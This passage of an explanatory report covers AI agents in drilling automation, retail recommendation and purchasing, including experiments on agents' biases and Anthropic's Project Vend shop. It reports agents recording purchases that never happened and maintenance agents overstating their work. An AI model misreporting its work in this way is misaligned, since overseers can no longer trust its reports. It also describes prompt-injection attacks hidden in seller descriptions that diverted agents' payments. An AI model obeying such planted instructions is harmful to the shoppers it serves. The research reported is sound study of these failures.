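where WOB is the weight on bit in lbf, *A* the area of the bit in square inches, *N* the rotary speed in revolutions per minute (rpm), *T* the torque in foot-pounds (ft-lbf) and ROP the rate of penetration in feet per hour. The first term is the work done by the weight as the bit moves down. The second is the work of rotation. In an hour the string makes 60*N* turns, and each turn takes 2π*T* of work, which gives the factor 120π. The result is in pounds per square inch (psi), because energy divided by volume has the dimensions of pressure.

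A 12.25-inch bit has an area of about 117.9 square inches. The table compares two settings.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on bit | 30,000 lbf | 36,000 lbf |
| Rotary speed | 120 rpm | 120 rpm |
| Torque | 8,000 ft-lbf | 9,000 ft-lbf |
| Rate of penetration | 60 ft/h | 90 ft/h |
| Work of the weight | 255 psi | 305 psi |
| Work of rotation | 51,200 psi | 38,400 psi |
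| MSE | 51,400 psi | 38,700 psi |

Nearly all the energy goes into rotation. At the second setting, the top drive delivers 12.5% more power and the bit removes 50% more rock, so the energy per unit of rock falls by a quarter. By this measure, the agent should keep the extra weight. Drillers have long made the same comparison by hand. *Optimization of Operating Parameters for Minimum Mechanical Specific Energy in Drilling*, a West Virginia University dissertation, describes the usual field method as trial and error.

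The MSE formula needs the torque at the bit, but rigs often measure torque at the surface, where the reading includes friction between the pipe and the wall of the hole. If friction accounts for 2,000 of the 8,000 ft-lbf at the first setting, the bit's own MSE is about 38,600 psi, a correction as large as the whole improvement in the table. A change in friction, for example as the well curves, can therefore look like a change in how well the bit is cutting.

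Companies use several versions of the MSE formula. JPT's *Drilling Data Raise Questions About Time of Events and Calculations* reports that this has caused problems for automation and that a proposed standard would return to the original equation. Some engineers also question the measure itself. In a paper summarised in JPT's *Mechanical Specific Energy*, Macpherson of the service company Baker Hughes defends MSE as a valid account of the energy delivered to the bit, but accepts that current measurements introduce errors and argues against comparing MSE with the rock's compressive strength. Many of these problems remain when a manager uses MSE to rank rigs, but an agent avoids them when it compares settings minutes apart on the same rig and in the same rock.

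### When the lowest energy is the wrong target

Vibration is one reason not to minimise MSE. A drill string several kilometres long behaves like a spring. In stick-slip, as Ottermo and colleagues explain, the bit slows or stops while the top drive keeps turning, the string winds up, and the bit then breaks loose and spins faster than the top drive. Extra weight makes the bit more likely to catch. Fox gives an example of a response that raises the rotary speed and reduces the weight. If the agent returns to a weight of 30,000 lbf, a torque of 8,000 ft-lbf and a drilling rate of 60 ft/h but turns the bit at 140 rpm, MSE rises to about 60,000 psi. An agent that scored settings only by MSE would reverse the increase in speed. Severe stick-slip wastes energy and can itself raise MSE, but by the time it does, the shocks may already have hit the equipment.

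Faster drilling also makes more cuttings. The bit in the example produces about 49 cubic feet of rock an hour at 60 ft/h and about 74 at 90 ft/h. MSE has no term for mud flow, so the score improves whether or not the mud can carry the extra rock away. Cuttings left in a steeply inclined hole settle on the low side and can pack around the pipe.

The cuttings add pressure as well. Suppose the bit is 10,000 feet down and the rock there will crack at 5,400 psi. Mud that weighs 10 pounds a gallon exerts 0.052 × 10 × 10,000 = 5,200 psi when it stands still. If pumping adds 80 psi and the cuttings add 90 psi at 60 ft/h, the total is 5,370 psi. At 90 ft/h with the same mud flow, the cuttings add about 135 psi and the total reaches 5,415 psi, which cracks the rock even though this setting has the better MSE.

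On wells with so little room, crews may use managed pressure drilling, in which adjustable valves and pumps control the well's pressure more precisely than the weight of the mud alone can. The agent then has to coordinate the speed of the bit with the valve settings. Even with the bit off the bottom, lowering the string too fast increases the pressure, and raising it too fast reduces it.

Engineers have the agent minimise mechanical specific energy (MSE) while keeping vibration, cuttings and pressure within limits. The limits change with depth. Fox describes "roadmaps" that set an acceptable range for each interval of the well, so the agent can optimise only within ranges the drilling team has approved. If the team misjudges the pressure in a rock layer, the agent can stay within every limit and still cause a kick.

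### What companies have reported from wells

SLB (2024) reported drilling 99% of a 2.6 km section in autonomous control mode at Peregrino C, a platform that the Norwegian company Equinor operates off Brazil. One program handled pipe and the sequence of equipment on the rig floor, another managed drilling at the bottom of the hole, and a third adjusted the steering. The 99% is a share of distance, which leaves about 26 metres outside autonomous mode. It does not show how often people stepped in. SLB also reported a 60% increase in rate of penetration (ROP) over five wells without stating the baseline. A 60% higher ROP cuts the time to drill a given distance by 37.5%. The saving for the whole well is smaller, because the crew also has to pull out the drill string and line the hole with steel casing.

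A later SLB campaign of 12 wells offers a better comparison because, according to JPT, SLB challenged its human operators to beat the software after the first two wells reached 85% autonomy. The autonomous system drilled 25% faster than the same technology in advisory mode and 48% faster than the average in manual mode. If the three modes were used in similar rock, advice alone made drilling about 18% faster than manual work (1.48/1.25 ≈ 1.18), which is more than a third of the full gain. If crews used manual mode mainly in difficult stretches, the comparison would overstate the agent's advantage.

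In conference paper SPE/IADC 223824, summarised by JPT, Halliburton reported that the average rate of penetration (ROP) in the Permian Basin, a large oilfield in Texas and New Mexico, was 20% higher than in human-led operations. The company also claimed that "overall drilling performance" improved by more than 80%. JPT does not define that phrase, which could cover anything from hours per well to the number of manual interventions.

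Fox's article reports results from the largest number of wells, more than 310, where Corva's software raised ROP by 10–15% and cut the number of times the crew had to run a new set of bottom-hole tools by 35–50%. The software was compared with people adjusting the autodriller by hand, so both cases included the basic automation. Fox also says that in many deployments, agreeing on one procedure for problems such as stick-slip created as much value as the automation. An operating company could write such a procedure without buying an agent, so to find out what the agent adds, it would have to compare wells drilled under the same procedure with and without the agent.

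Linking steering software directly to the rig is not new. Chmela, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Permian data show benefits of fully automated directional drilling*, described software that started, carried out and ended slides through the rig's control system while remote specialists watched. The wells reported in 2025 and 2026 join more functions in one loop:

- **North Sea, February 2025.** Halliburton and the automation company Sekal combined steering, mud hydraulics and rig equipment in one control system for Equinor, according to World Oil's *Halliburton, Sekal deliver world's first automated on-bottom drilling system for Equinor* (2025).
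- **Oman, 2025.** Oil Gas Technology's *Halliburton and Nabors bring drilling automation to the forefront* reports closed-loop drilling on land, both with the string turning and in slides.
- **Guyana, March 2026.** Halliburton (2026) says its system, working with ExxonMobil and others, interpreted the rock around the bit and steered to stay in the reservoir. The section finished about 15% ahead of plan, and moving the string in and out took about 33% less time.
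- **Indonesia, July 2026.** Halliburton and the Italian company Eni added managed pressure drilling to the loop on a deepwater exploration well. World Oil's *Halliburton, Eni achieve industry-first closed-loop rig automation in deepwater Indonesia* (2026) gives an efficiency gain of more than 15%, with no baseline.

A plan is a weak comparison because planners allow time for trouble. If a plan allows ten days and an ordinary crew would have needed nine, finishing in eight and a half days is 15% ahead of plan but only about 6% faster than the crew. The trade magazine Offshore reports that the driller did not have to touch the controls during the Guyana reservoir section, a claim that is not in Halliburton's own announcement.

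Some automated rigs have no agent in the strict sense. Dang (2026) reports in *Exxon turns to automated drilling in the Permian* that ExxonMobil has two automated rigs among more than 30 in the Permian and wants half the fleet automated by 2028. On the rig that Dang describes, a contractor uses on-screen controls to start each movement of the robots, which move pipes weighing about 2,000 pounds. The main benefit is that people can stay off the rig floor, where most rig accidents happen.

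The way companies pay for drilling may also slow adoption. In another paper that JPT summarises, Halliburton and Equinor call the business model a bigger obstacle than the technology, citing service contracts and rigs hired by the day. A contractor on a day rate earns less from a well that finishes early, unless its contract includes a share of the saving.

### ADNOC's rigs and its seismic agent

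ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, has connected more than 120 onshore and offshore rigs to an AI-enabled operations centre. SLB (2026), which supplies the software, describes dashboards, analytics and insights that help engineers spot risks and decide faster. By that description, the centre helps people decide, and people still give the commands. SLB says the centre will help ADNOC move towards more autonomous operations.

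The same technology can support decisions or control equipment. In an audit of one of Equinor's automated systems, the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway described a digital copy of the well that can do both. JPT's *Autonomous Directional Drilling and Geosteering Enhances Real-Time Decision-Making* describes ADNOC's separate work on software that steers the tools behind the bit with little human intervention. The figure of 120 rigs applies to the operations centre, not to that steering software.

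According to ADNOC, the centre cuts engineering effort by 30–40% and lets each engineer support two to three times as many rigs. The first figure does not fully account for the second. If each rig needs 40% less work, an engineer can cover about 1.7 times as many. The rest of the increase would have to come from a different measure of effort or from less attention to each rig. A company planning to cut staff based on the larger figure should find out which.

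ADNOC also has an agent for exploration, the search for oil and gas before drilling. In a seismic survey, crews send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes, and geologists trace rock layers and faults in the resulting images. ENERGYai, from the Abu Dhabi company AIQ, combines a large language model with agents trained for such tasks. Oilfield Technology's *AIQ and SLB to advance development and deployment of Agentic AI Solution* reported in August 2025 that ENERGYai's seismic agent made interpretation ten times faster and 70% more precise. These early results came from a test environment that used 15% of ADNOC's data and covered two fields. Deployment was due to begin in the last quarter of 2025.

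The claimed 70% gain in precision is hard to use without the starting value. In statistics, precision is the share of the items a system picks out that are correct, and it cannot exceed 100%. A relative rise of 70% would mean that the starting value was below 59%, while a rise of 70 percentage points would mean that it was at most 30%. The word may also refer to how accurately the agent places a boundary. Whichever meaning applies, a test on two fields of a company with 70 years of data is a poor guide to how the agent would perform in a new region with no wells to check against.

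A seismic agent's mistakes can reach the rig through the well plan, even though the agent moves no equipment. If it places a fault in the wrong position, engineers may expect normal pressure where the rock holds high-pressure gas, and the drilling agent will then work within the wrong limits. This risk is greater on exploration wells because the crew has less experience of the area. JPT reports that one operator, which estimated that hole problems caused 22% of its unproductive time, used an advisory system on a wildcat well in the Gulf of Mexico. Some companies now go beyond advice on exploration wells, as Eni and Halliburton did with a closed-loop system in Indonesia.

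### How drilling goes wrong and what the readings show

Pipe gets stuck when cuttings pack around it, the hole closes in or mud pressure holds it against the wall. Before that happens, torque often rises and the string becomes harder to lift. Pump pressure also rises if cuttings are blocking the mud's path up the hole. MSE may rise too, but harder rock, vibration or a worn bit also raise it, so the technical site Drilling Metrics calls it a poor diagnosis on its own. An agent that mistakes packed cuttings for harder rock may add weight and produce more cuttings. A driller who sees torque and pump pressure rise together would normally stop drilling and clean the hole first.

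On Norway's Gjøa field, a string got stuck at about 2,582 metres as the crew pulled it out. The crew broke the string trying to free it, and 150 metres of pipe fell into the well, according to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, which investigated. An agent needs limits on both the pulling and pushing force it may apply.

A kick may at first look like good drilling, because ROP can jump when the bit enters a softer layer that holds gas. At the first setting in the table, a jump from 60 to 90 ft/h with no other change would lower MSE to about 34,400 psi, a better score than the agent got by adding weight. An optimiser that uses only MSE would keep drilling. More mud coming out of the well than going in is a more reliable sign. If the pumps send down 800 gallons a minute and 820 come back, the well gains ten barrels in 21 minutes. A flow meter that reads 3% low would show 795 gallons and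 hide the kick, so the crew also watches the level in the mud tanks.

In closed-loop control, a faulty sensor can cause the controller to issue wrong commands as well as mislead the crew. If the pressure target is 5,350 psi and a faulty gauge sticks at 5,420, the controller opens the valve to lower the pressure. The reading stays the same, so the controller opens the valve further, and the real pressure falls until fluid can enter the well. A command that doesn't change the reading is a sign of this fault. An agent can check the gauge against a second one, or against the pressure that a hydraulic model predicts, and stop when they disagree.

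The driller may then have to take over in the middle of the problem. On the well with the stuck gauge, the driller takes over with the valve too far open and a false pressure reading, and closing the valve too quickly could crack the rock. Fox describes a milder misunderstanding, in which an agent reduces the weight on bit (WOB) because of shocks, as its procedure requires, and the driller assumes the software is underperforming. If the driller puts the weight back by hand, the shocks return. Some operating companies now require the agent to show a reason for every action, such as "Reducing WOB due to elevated shock levels". The record can also reveal a bad handover, when a driller reverses the agent's last command within a minute of taking control.

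Programs can also pass control to one another. A drillship described in JPT's *Global Deepwater Drilling Project Derives Drilling Parameters With AI Application* ran an autonomous drilling system alongside two other automation systems, with set protocols for these handovers. Without such protocols, two controllers could adjust the same hoist in opposite directions.

### Incidents involving automated functions

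A failure similar to the stuck-gauge example happened on the rig Mærsk Gallant. A faulty sensor caused the automatic valve used for managed pressure drilling to open too far, and the well's pressure dropped until the drilling team understood the situation. Ottermo and colleagues cite it as an example of an automated system contributing to a well control incident. The automatic function controlled pressure and did not choose how to drill, but an optimiser that adjusts weight, speed and valve together depends on the same kind of sensor.

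Automatic protection can fail too. The blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on top of the well, is meant to protect the well when the mud no longer holds the pressure. Its shear ram is a pair of blades meant to cut the pipe and seal the well. On the rig West Hercules, the shear ram activated automatically while the crew was preparing to drill the next section. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found that the blades failed to cut the pipe. An operating company should not give an agent wider limits on the assumption that the last barrier will always work.

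In September 2025, about 930 kg of gas leaked on the rig Deepsea Bollsta while it was working on an Equinor well. Automatic gas detection cut off possible ignition sources, and the crew activated the blowout preventer, which closed after 71 seconds, according to Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Implements New BOP Rule After Deepsea Bollsta Gas Incident*. The regulator, now called Havtil, criticised the calibration of a logging tool, the use of technology not qualified to identify gas, the failure to use pressure data the company had, and the noise in the driller's cabin. No drilling agent caused this leak, but an agent with the same data would have misjudged the well in the same way.

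The small number of published cases is weak evidence that automated drilling is safe, because companies do not record incidents consistently. Ottermo's team at SINTEF interviewed 37 people from oil companies, drilling contractors and suppliers, and found that companies report stoppages more systematically than smaller faults. The companies had no common format for sharing reports and no well-established internal rules on which near misses to report. If a driller notices a wrong set-point and corrects it in time, the only record may be a line in the daily log. Interviewees also worried that more paperwork would distract the driller from the well, so the team recommends that the systems record and report such events automatically.

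## How recommender and purchasing agents set goods in motion

A recommender moves goods indirectly. Shoppers buy what it ranks high, and other software uses those sales to forecast demand and reorder stock. Purchasing agents now also make some of the choices for shoppers. A bad set-point on a drilling rig often shows on a gauge within minutes, but people may not notice that a product was over-promoted until weeks later, when a warehouse is full of it.

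### From a ranked list to the doorstep

When a shopper opens a retail site, software narrows the catalogue to a few hundred candidates, such as products that people with similar purchases bought. A ranking model then scores each one, for example by simply multiplying the chance of a purchase by the profit. If the shopper has a 2% chance of buying an electric kettle and the retailer earns $8 on it, the kettle scores 16 cents. A rival product with a 1.5% chance and a $10 profit scores 15 cents and appears below it. A retailer may also lower the score of goods that are out of stock, since showing them wastes space.

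Each sale enters the record from which a forecasting model estimates future demand. A simple reorder rule is

order = forecast demand until the next delivery + safety stock − stock on hand or on its way.

Suppose the next delivery is four weeks off, the safety stock is 80 kettles and the retailer has 300. With a forecast of 100 a week, the rule orders 400 + 80 − 300 = 180. With a forecast of 130, it orders 520 + 80 − 300 = 300. The 30% higher forecast raises the order by two-thirds because the existing stock is fixed, so the new order has to cover the whole increase.

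Software then decides how to divide the delivery among warehouses, so that kettles are close to the people likely to buy them. When an order arrives, the software picks a warehouse, sends a robot to bring the right shelf to a worker, shows the worker what to take and assigns the parcel to a van's route.

Large retailers have described automating most of these links. In 2003, Amazon engineers published their method of recommending products based on similar purchases. In 2022, Amazon researchers led by Dhruv Madeka described a system that learns how many units to order by replaying the histories of past products. Walmart agreed that year to install robotic systems from Symbotic in all 42 of its regional distribution centres. In July 2025, Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot and a model that coordinates the robots' movements. The company estimates that the model improves their travel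 time by 10%. These accounts describe what the software does but not how often staff overrule an order or a route.

### When a promotion feeds its own forecast

The ordering system that Madeka's team described relies on the assumption that past demand would have been the same whatever quantity the retailer had ordered. This assumption is reasonable for many goods, but it fails when the ranker favours items in stock.

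Suppose a retailer sells 100 kettles a week and a promotion lifts sales by 30%, to 130. The forecasting model has no record of the promotion and treats 130 as ordinary demand, so the retailer orders more. The larger stock moves the kettle higher on the page, which lifts sales by another 30%.

| Round | Forecast at the start | Sales after the better placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 |
| 2 | 130 | 169 |
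| 3 | 169 | 220 |

After *n* rounds, weekly sales are 100 × 1.3ⁿ, which gives about 220 after three. The forecast looks accurate throughout because each order helps to cause the sales that match it. If sales drop back to 100 when the promotion ends, and the supplier has six weeks of orders in progress at 220 a week, 720 surplus kettles arrive. The growth also can't continue for long, because the kettle eventually reaches the top of the page. If the software keeps adding 30% after that, it orders kettles that nobody buys.

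A retailer can find out what demand would be without the promotion by not recommending the kettle to a random tenth of its customers. In the third round, these customers buy about 10 kettles a week and the other nine-tenths buy about 198. Scaled up to all customers, that is 100 without recommendations and 220 with them, so the promotion accounts for 120 sales a week. The retailer loses about 12 sales a week by running the test.

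Ten sales are too few to judge by, since chance could easily make them 7 or 13. Over 16 weeks, the group would buy about 160 kettles, and the estimate of 100 a week would usually be within about 15 of the true figure. The retailer should also compare what the two groups spend on all kettles. If most of the 120 extra buyers would otherwise have bought another model, the promotion has mostly moved sales from that model, which may now be getting a lower forecast, less stock and a less prominent place on the page.

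The promotion can also affect the comparison group. If promoted sales earn the kettle a "best seller" badge that everyone sees, the badge raises sales in that group, and the retailer will overestimate the underlying demand. The retailer still needs enough stock for the promoted sales while the promotion lasts, so it has to estimate sales both during the promotion and after it stops.

### What a purchasing agent does

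A shopper might tell a purchasing agent to "buy a quiet kettle for under $50, delivered by Friday". Software can check the price and date, but the agent has to interpret "quiet", and the shopper hasn't specified the brand, the seller or the returns policy. The agent searches one or more shops, opens some of the results, compares them and picks one.

To pay, the agent needs proof that the shopper authorised the purchase. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's payment protocol for agents, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" for this. A mandate for the kettle might set a maximum of $50 and expire on Friday. The signature lets a shop check that nobody has altered the mandate, but not whether this is the kettle the shopper wanted.

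Human approval is least disruptive just before payment, when no goods have moved. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) examines when an agent might buy without asking. It varies one condition at a time: whether the shopper can return the item, how the price compares with the budget, whether the seller has ratings, and whether there is evidence that the item has the quality the shopper asked for. With a $50 budget, its cases would include a $60 kettle and a $6 kettle from an unrated seller with no explanation for the low price. A simple spending limit would block only the $60 kettle.

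Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature buys from other brands' sites, and the company also has an assistant, "Alexa for Shopping". Both appear among the sources of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026). OpenAI announced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 but has since turned away from it, according to a panellist quoted in Kahn's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026). Another panellist said in June 2026 that customers still could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase, partly because retailers block outside agents. Amazon has gone to court over an agent made by Perplexity.

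*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. A person who asks a chatbot about kettles and then buys one themselves counts as assisted, so these figures measure the use of AI for advice far more than the delegation of purchases to it.

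### How placement and badges sway the choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiment on what purchasing agents choose. They built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and asked an agent to pick a good one for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page with random positions and badges and small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. Because the changes were random, differences in the agent's choices come from the changes themselves, not from a better product happening to have the badge.

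They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fitted a standard choice model to the results. Each product *j* gets a utility *U*ⱼ, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price and reviews, and the agent chooses it with probability

*P*ⱼ = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to the utility, which multiplies the product's weight by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A product with a 10% chance has 10 of every 100 units of weight. With the badge it has 28.9 of 118.9, or 24.3%.

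| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A product's position on the page also had a large effect. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had about the same effect as halving its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the move offset a price rise of only 17%. The models also favoured different columns, so no single place on the page was best for all of them. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, and it remained when they received a plain ranked list instead of a picture of the page.

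Even without conflicting signals, the agents missed some better offers. When one product was identical to the rest except for a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%.

When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and market shares shifted substantially among the products. This may be the most troublesome result for the chain of forecasts and reorders. If many of a retailer's customers used that agent, demand would jump for some goods and fall for others on the day of the update, although no customer had changed their mind.

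The mock shop had no product pages to open, and the shopper had no stated needs. Position would matter less if the agent had a real instruction with a budget and a purpose. Allouah and colleagues found that telling the agents to put price first made them much more sensitive to price and weakened the effect of the badge, though some position effect remained.

### When sellers answer back

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace puts agents on both sides of the sale. In its larger version, 100 customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses, whose own agents answer questions and send offers. All the customers and businesses are synthetic. The value of a deal to the customer is

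*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price paid and *V* is what having the need met is worth, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the deal includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average and the agent pays $18, the customer gains $22. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating that the customer asked for, the customer loses $18.

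When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with ordinary search, and a longer list of results lowered performance further. Going from three results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

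All the models strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time. In many cases they almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, although in their least biased case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, the advantage was about 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). Taking the first acceptable offer does no harm when all the offers are alike, but the customer pays more than necessary when a cheaper one arrives a few seconds later, and businesses learn to spend money on faster replies instead of lower prices.

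The team also let businesses cheat by claiming false awards, inventing reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their own descriptions, an attack known as prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business.

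Honest sellers can influence agents as well. In Allouah's mock shop, a second model rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The new text made no significant difference in 18 of 24 combinations of product category and buying model, but it raised the product's share of sales by 9 to about 24 percentage points in the other six.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) compares such sales phrases by converting their effects into money. The researchers showed an agent two equivalent products, added a sentence to one and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increases that cancelled their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, an agent would be as likely to choose headphones with the sentence at $121.40 as the same pair without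 it at $100. One of the largest effects came from rewording "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", which adds no information. The audit included 113,472 trials, mostly on older models, with GPT-4o as the reference.

### Whether newer models repeat the errors

Newer models make fewer mistakes in a neutral shop, but they still make many when the shop controls what they see first. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, on its low setting, made the best purchase in all 60 runs of 20 shopping tasks in a neutral shop. When the shop used eight techniques to steer it, the rate fell to 51.7%. Used alone, sponsored placement and preferential ranking did the most damage, followed by fees revealed late, while scarcity messages and trust badges had little effect.

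Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about invented facts, with one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and swapped the order in which search returned them. Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full at the start, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. A shopping agent works in the same way, reading short listings and deciding which to open, though the study did not test shopping.

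The two models went wrong at different stages. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the correct document in 58 of 200 runs and never gave the wrong answer in those runs, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Requiring an agent to open at least three listings before buying might therefore help with Opus 5 but do little for Sol.

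*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most of the models it tested, and more in people. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing the position of items moved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points, but labels such as "Sold 50k+ units" cut every model's accuracy in the shopping test by 18.5 to 24.5 points. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between listings for software tools. When both listings were neutral, GPT-5.4 mini chose the first far more often and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second. If two listings are equally good, a habit of choosing the first does not hurt the buyer, but it matters a great deal to the seller listed second.

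These results suggest that position matters most when the agent has to decide what to read, and that popularity claims still influence recent models. A company choosing an agent should test it in the shops where it will buy, and repeat the test after every model update.

### A shop run by a language model

Shopping agents in laboratory tests make one choice at a time, but in spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the office chat system. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge and acted as its wholesaler.

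The agent found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes after an employee asked for one as a joke, then sold them for less than it had paid. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. It announced an end to the discounts but was offering them again within days. For a time, it told customers to send payment to an account that did not exist.

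Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a browser and an inventory record that always showed what each item had cost. By the end, the shop had few loss-making weeks and had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

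A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the executive agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. A supervising agent is therefore a weak check when it is built on the same model as the agent it supervises.

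Both agents were also ready to sign a contract to lock in a January price for onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The agent had no access to payment, so a person had to confirm every purchase. The better results therefore reflect an agent that could buy only with approval.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has since put its agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where one hired two employees, and a café in Sweden that passed a labour inspection. The company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, doubts that people could run the vending machine much better, but he gives no financial accounts to support this and has a commercial interest in the idea.

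In a more informative test in 2026, about 25 journalists asked an Andon agent called Vendo to obtain supplies for a conference and then tried to trick it. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a request backed by a forged letter. But when dozens of orders came in at once, it lost track of several, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event, so the goods only just arrived in time. Lichtenberg does not name the model, so it is unclear whether the newest ones would do better. IBM's researchers found the same fault of false reporting in maintenance agents that overstated what they had completed.

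### Unsafe goods and wrong orders

A ranker that maximises expected profit does not account for whether a product is dangerous. If a cheap heater sells well before it causes any fires, its score rises and the reorder system buys more of it. Early signs of danger appear in returns and customer complaints, which may be in a different database from the ranker's sales data. A retailer can link the two so that when a few reviews contain words such as "smoke" or "shock", the system hides the product until someone has checked it.

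Such goods reach large marketplaces. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission ordered Amazon to deal with more than 400,000 products sold through its site, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm. The order concerned the sale of the products, so it does not show how many buyers found them through a recommendation.

An excessive order usually shows up first as a gap between the order and the forecast. If a shop needs 400 cases and the agent orders 4,000, a limit on the ratio of order to forecast would stop the order before a lorry leaves. A false record like Vendo's is harder to spot because the agent's own notes look normal, so someone has to compare them with the supplier's confirmations. An order with no confirmation after a day is a warning sign.

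Manipulation by a seller is harder to see, since the purchase goes through and the product works. A company can look for a supplier whose share of orders rises even though its price and quality haven't changed. The company can also give the agent the same options twice, once with the seller's full description and once with only the specifications. If the agent chooses differently, the seller's wording affected its decision.

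An agent can also manipulate its own customer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. A chatbot that argued for sponsored e-books got many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, the groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers did not establish that the persuaded customers valued their books less.

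### The pace of work in the warehouse

A warehouse worker experiences all of this software as a stream of tasks. The forecast determines how many people are on shift, the promised delivery time sets a deadline, and the system issues the next item as soon as the worker has scanned the last. At 300 items an hour, a worker has 12 seconds for each. If the kettle's promotion raises sales from 100 to 220 and the manager hasn't added staff, either the queue grows or workers get less than 12 seconds per item.

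When robots bring shelves to warehouse workers, the workers no longer walk between aisles or pull heavy carts, but they repeat the same reach and twist more often. The injury data fit this account. Gordon Burtch and colleagues compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found that severe injuries were about 40% lower in those with robots, while less severe injuries were 77% higher. A company that tracks only severe injuries would see an improvement and miss the rise in sprains and strains.

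In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee reported that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and described internal Amazon studies that linked the speed of work to injuries. Amazon rejected the report as misleading and said the internal analysis was flawed. The industry comparison can't separate the effect of software from that of robots, the mix of goods or how fully each company records minor injuries. The same month, Amazon settled with the US workplace safety regulator over ergonomic hazards that inspectors had cited at ten sites. It paid $145,000 and agreed to measures across its warehouses.

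An operating company can make a better comparison with its own records. The standard US injury rate is

rate = injuries × 200,000 / hours worked,

where 200,000 hours is a year's work for 100 full-time employees. A site with 60 injuries in two million hours has a rate of 6. If the company raises the pace at some sites and leaves similar ones alone, the difference in rates shows what the change did, provided that workers at both report their injuries. Strain injuries build up over months, so the company should also watch faster signals, such as skipped breaks, visits to the first-aid room and the share of workers who fall behind the set rate. If many fall behind in the same week, the likeliest cause is the schedule.

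## Deciding how much authority to give and setting the limits

An agent rarely needs the same authority for everything it does. A maintenance agent might safely book an inspection by itself but need a planner's approval before shutting down a pump. A company therefore has to choose a level of authority for each kind of action and enforce it with limits that the agent cannot change.

### Five questions about an action

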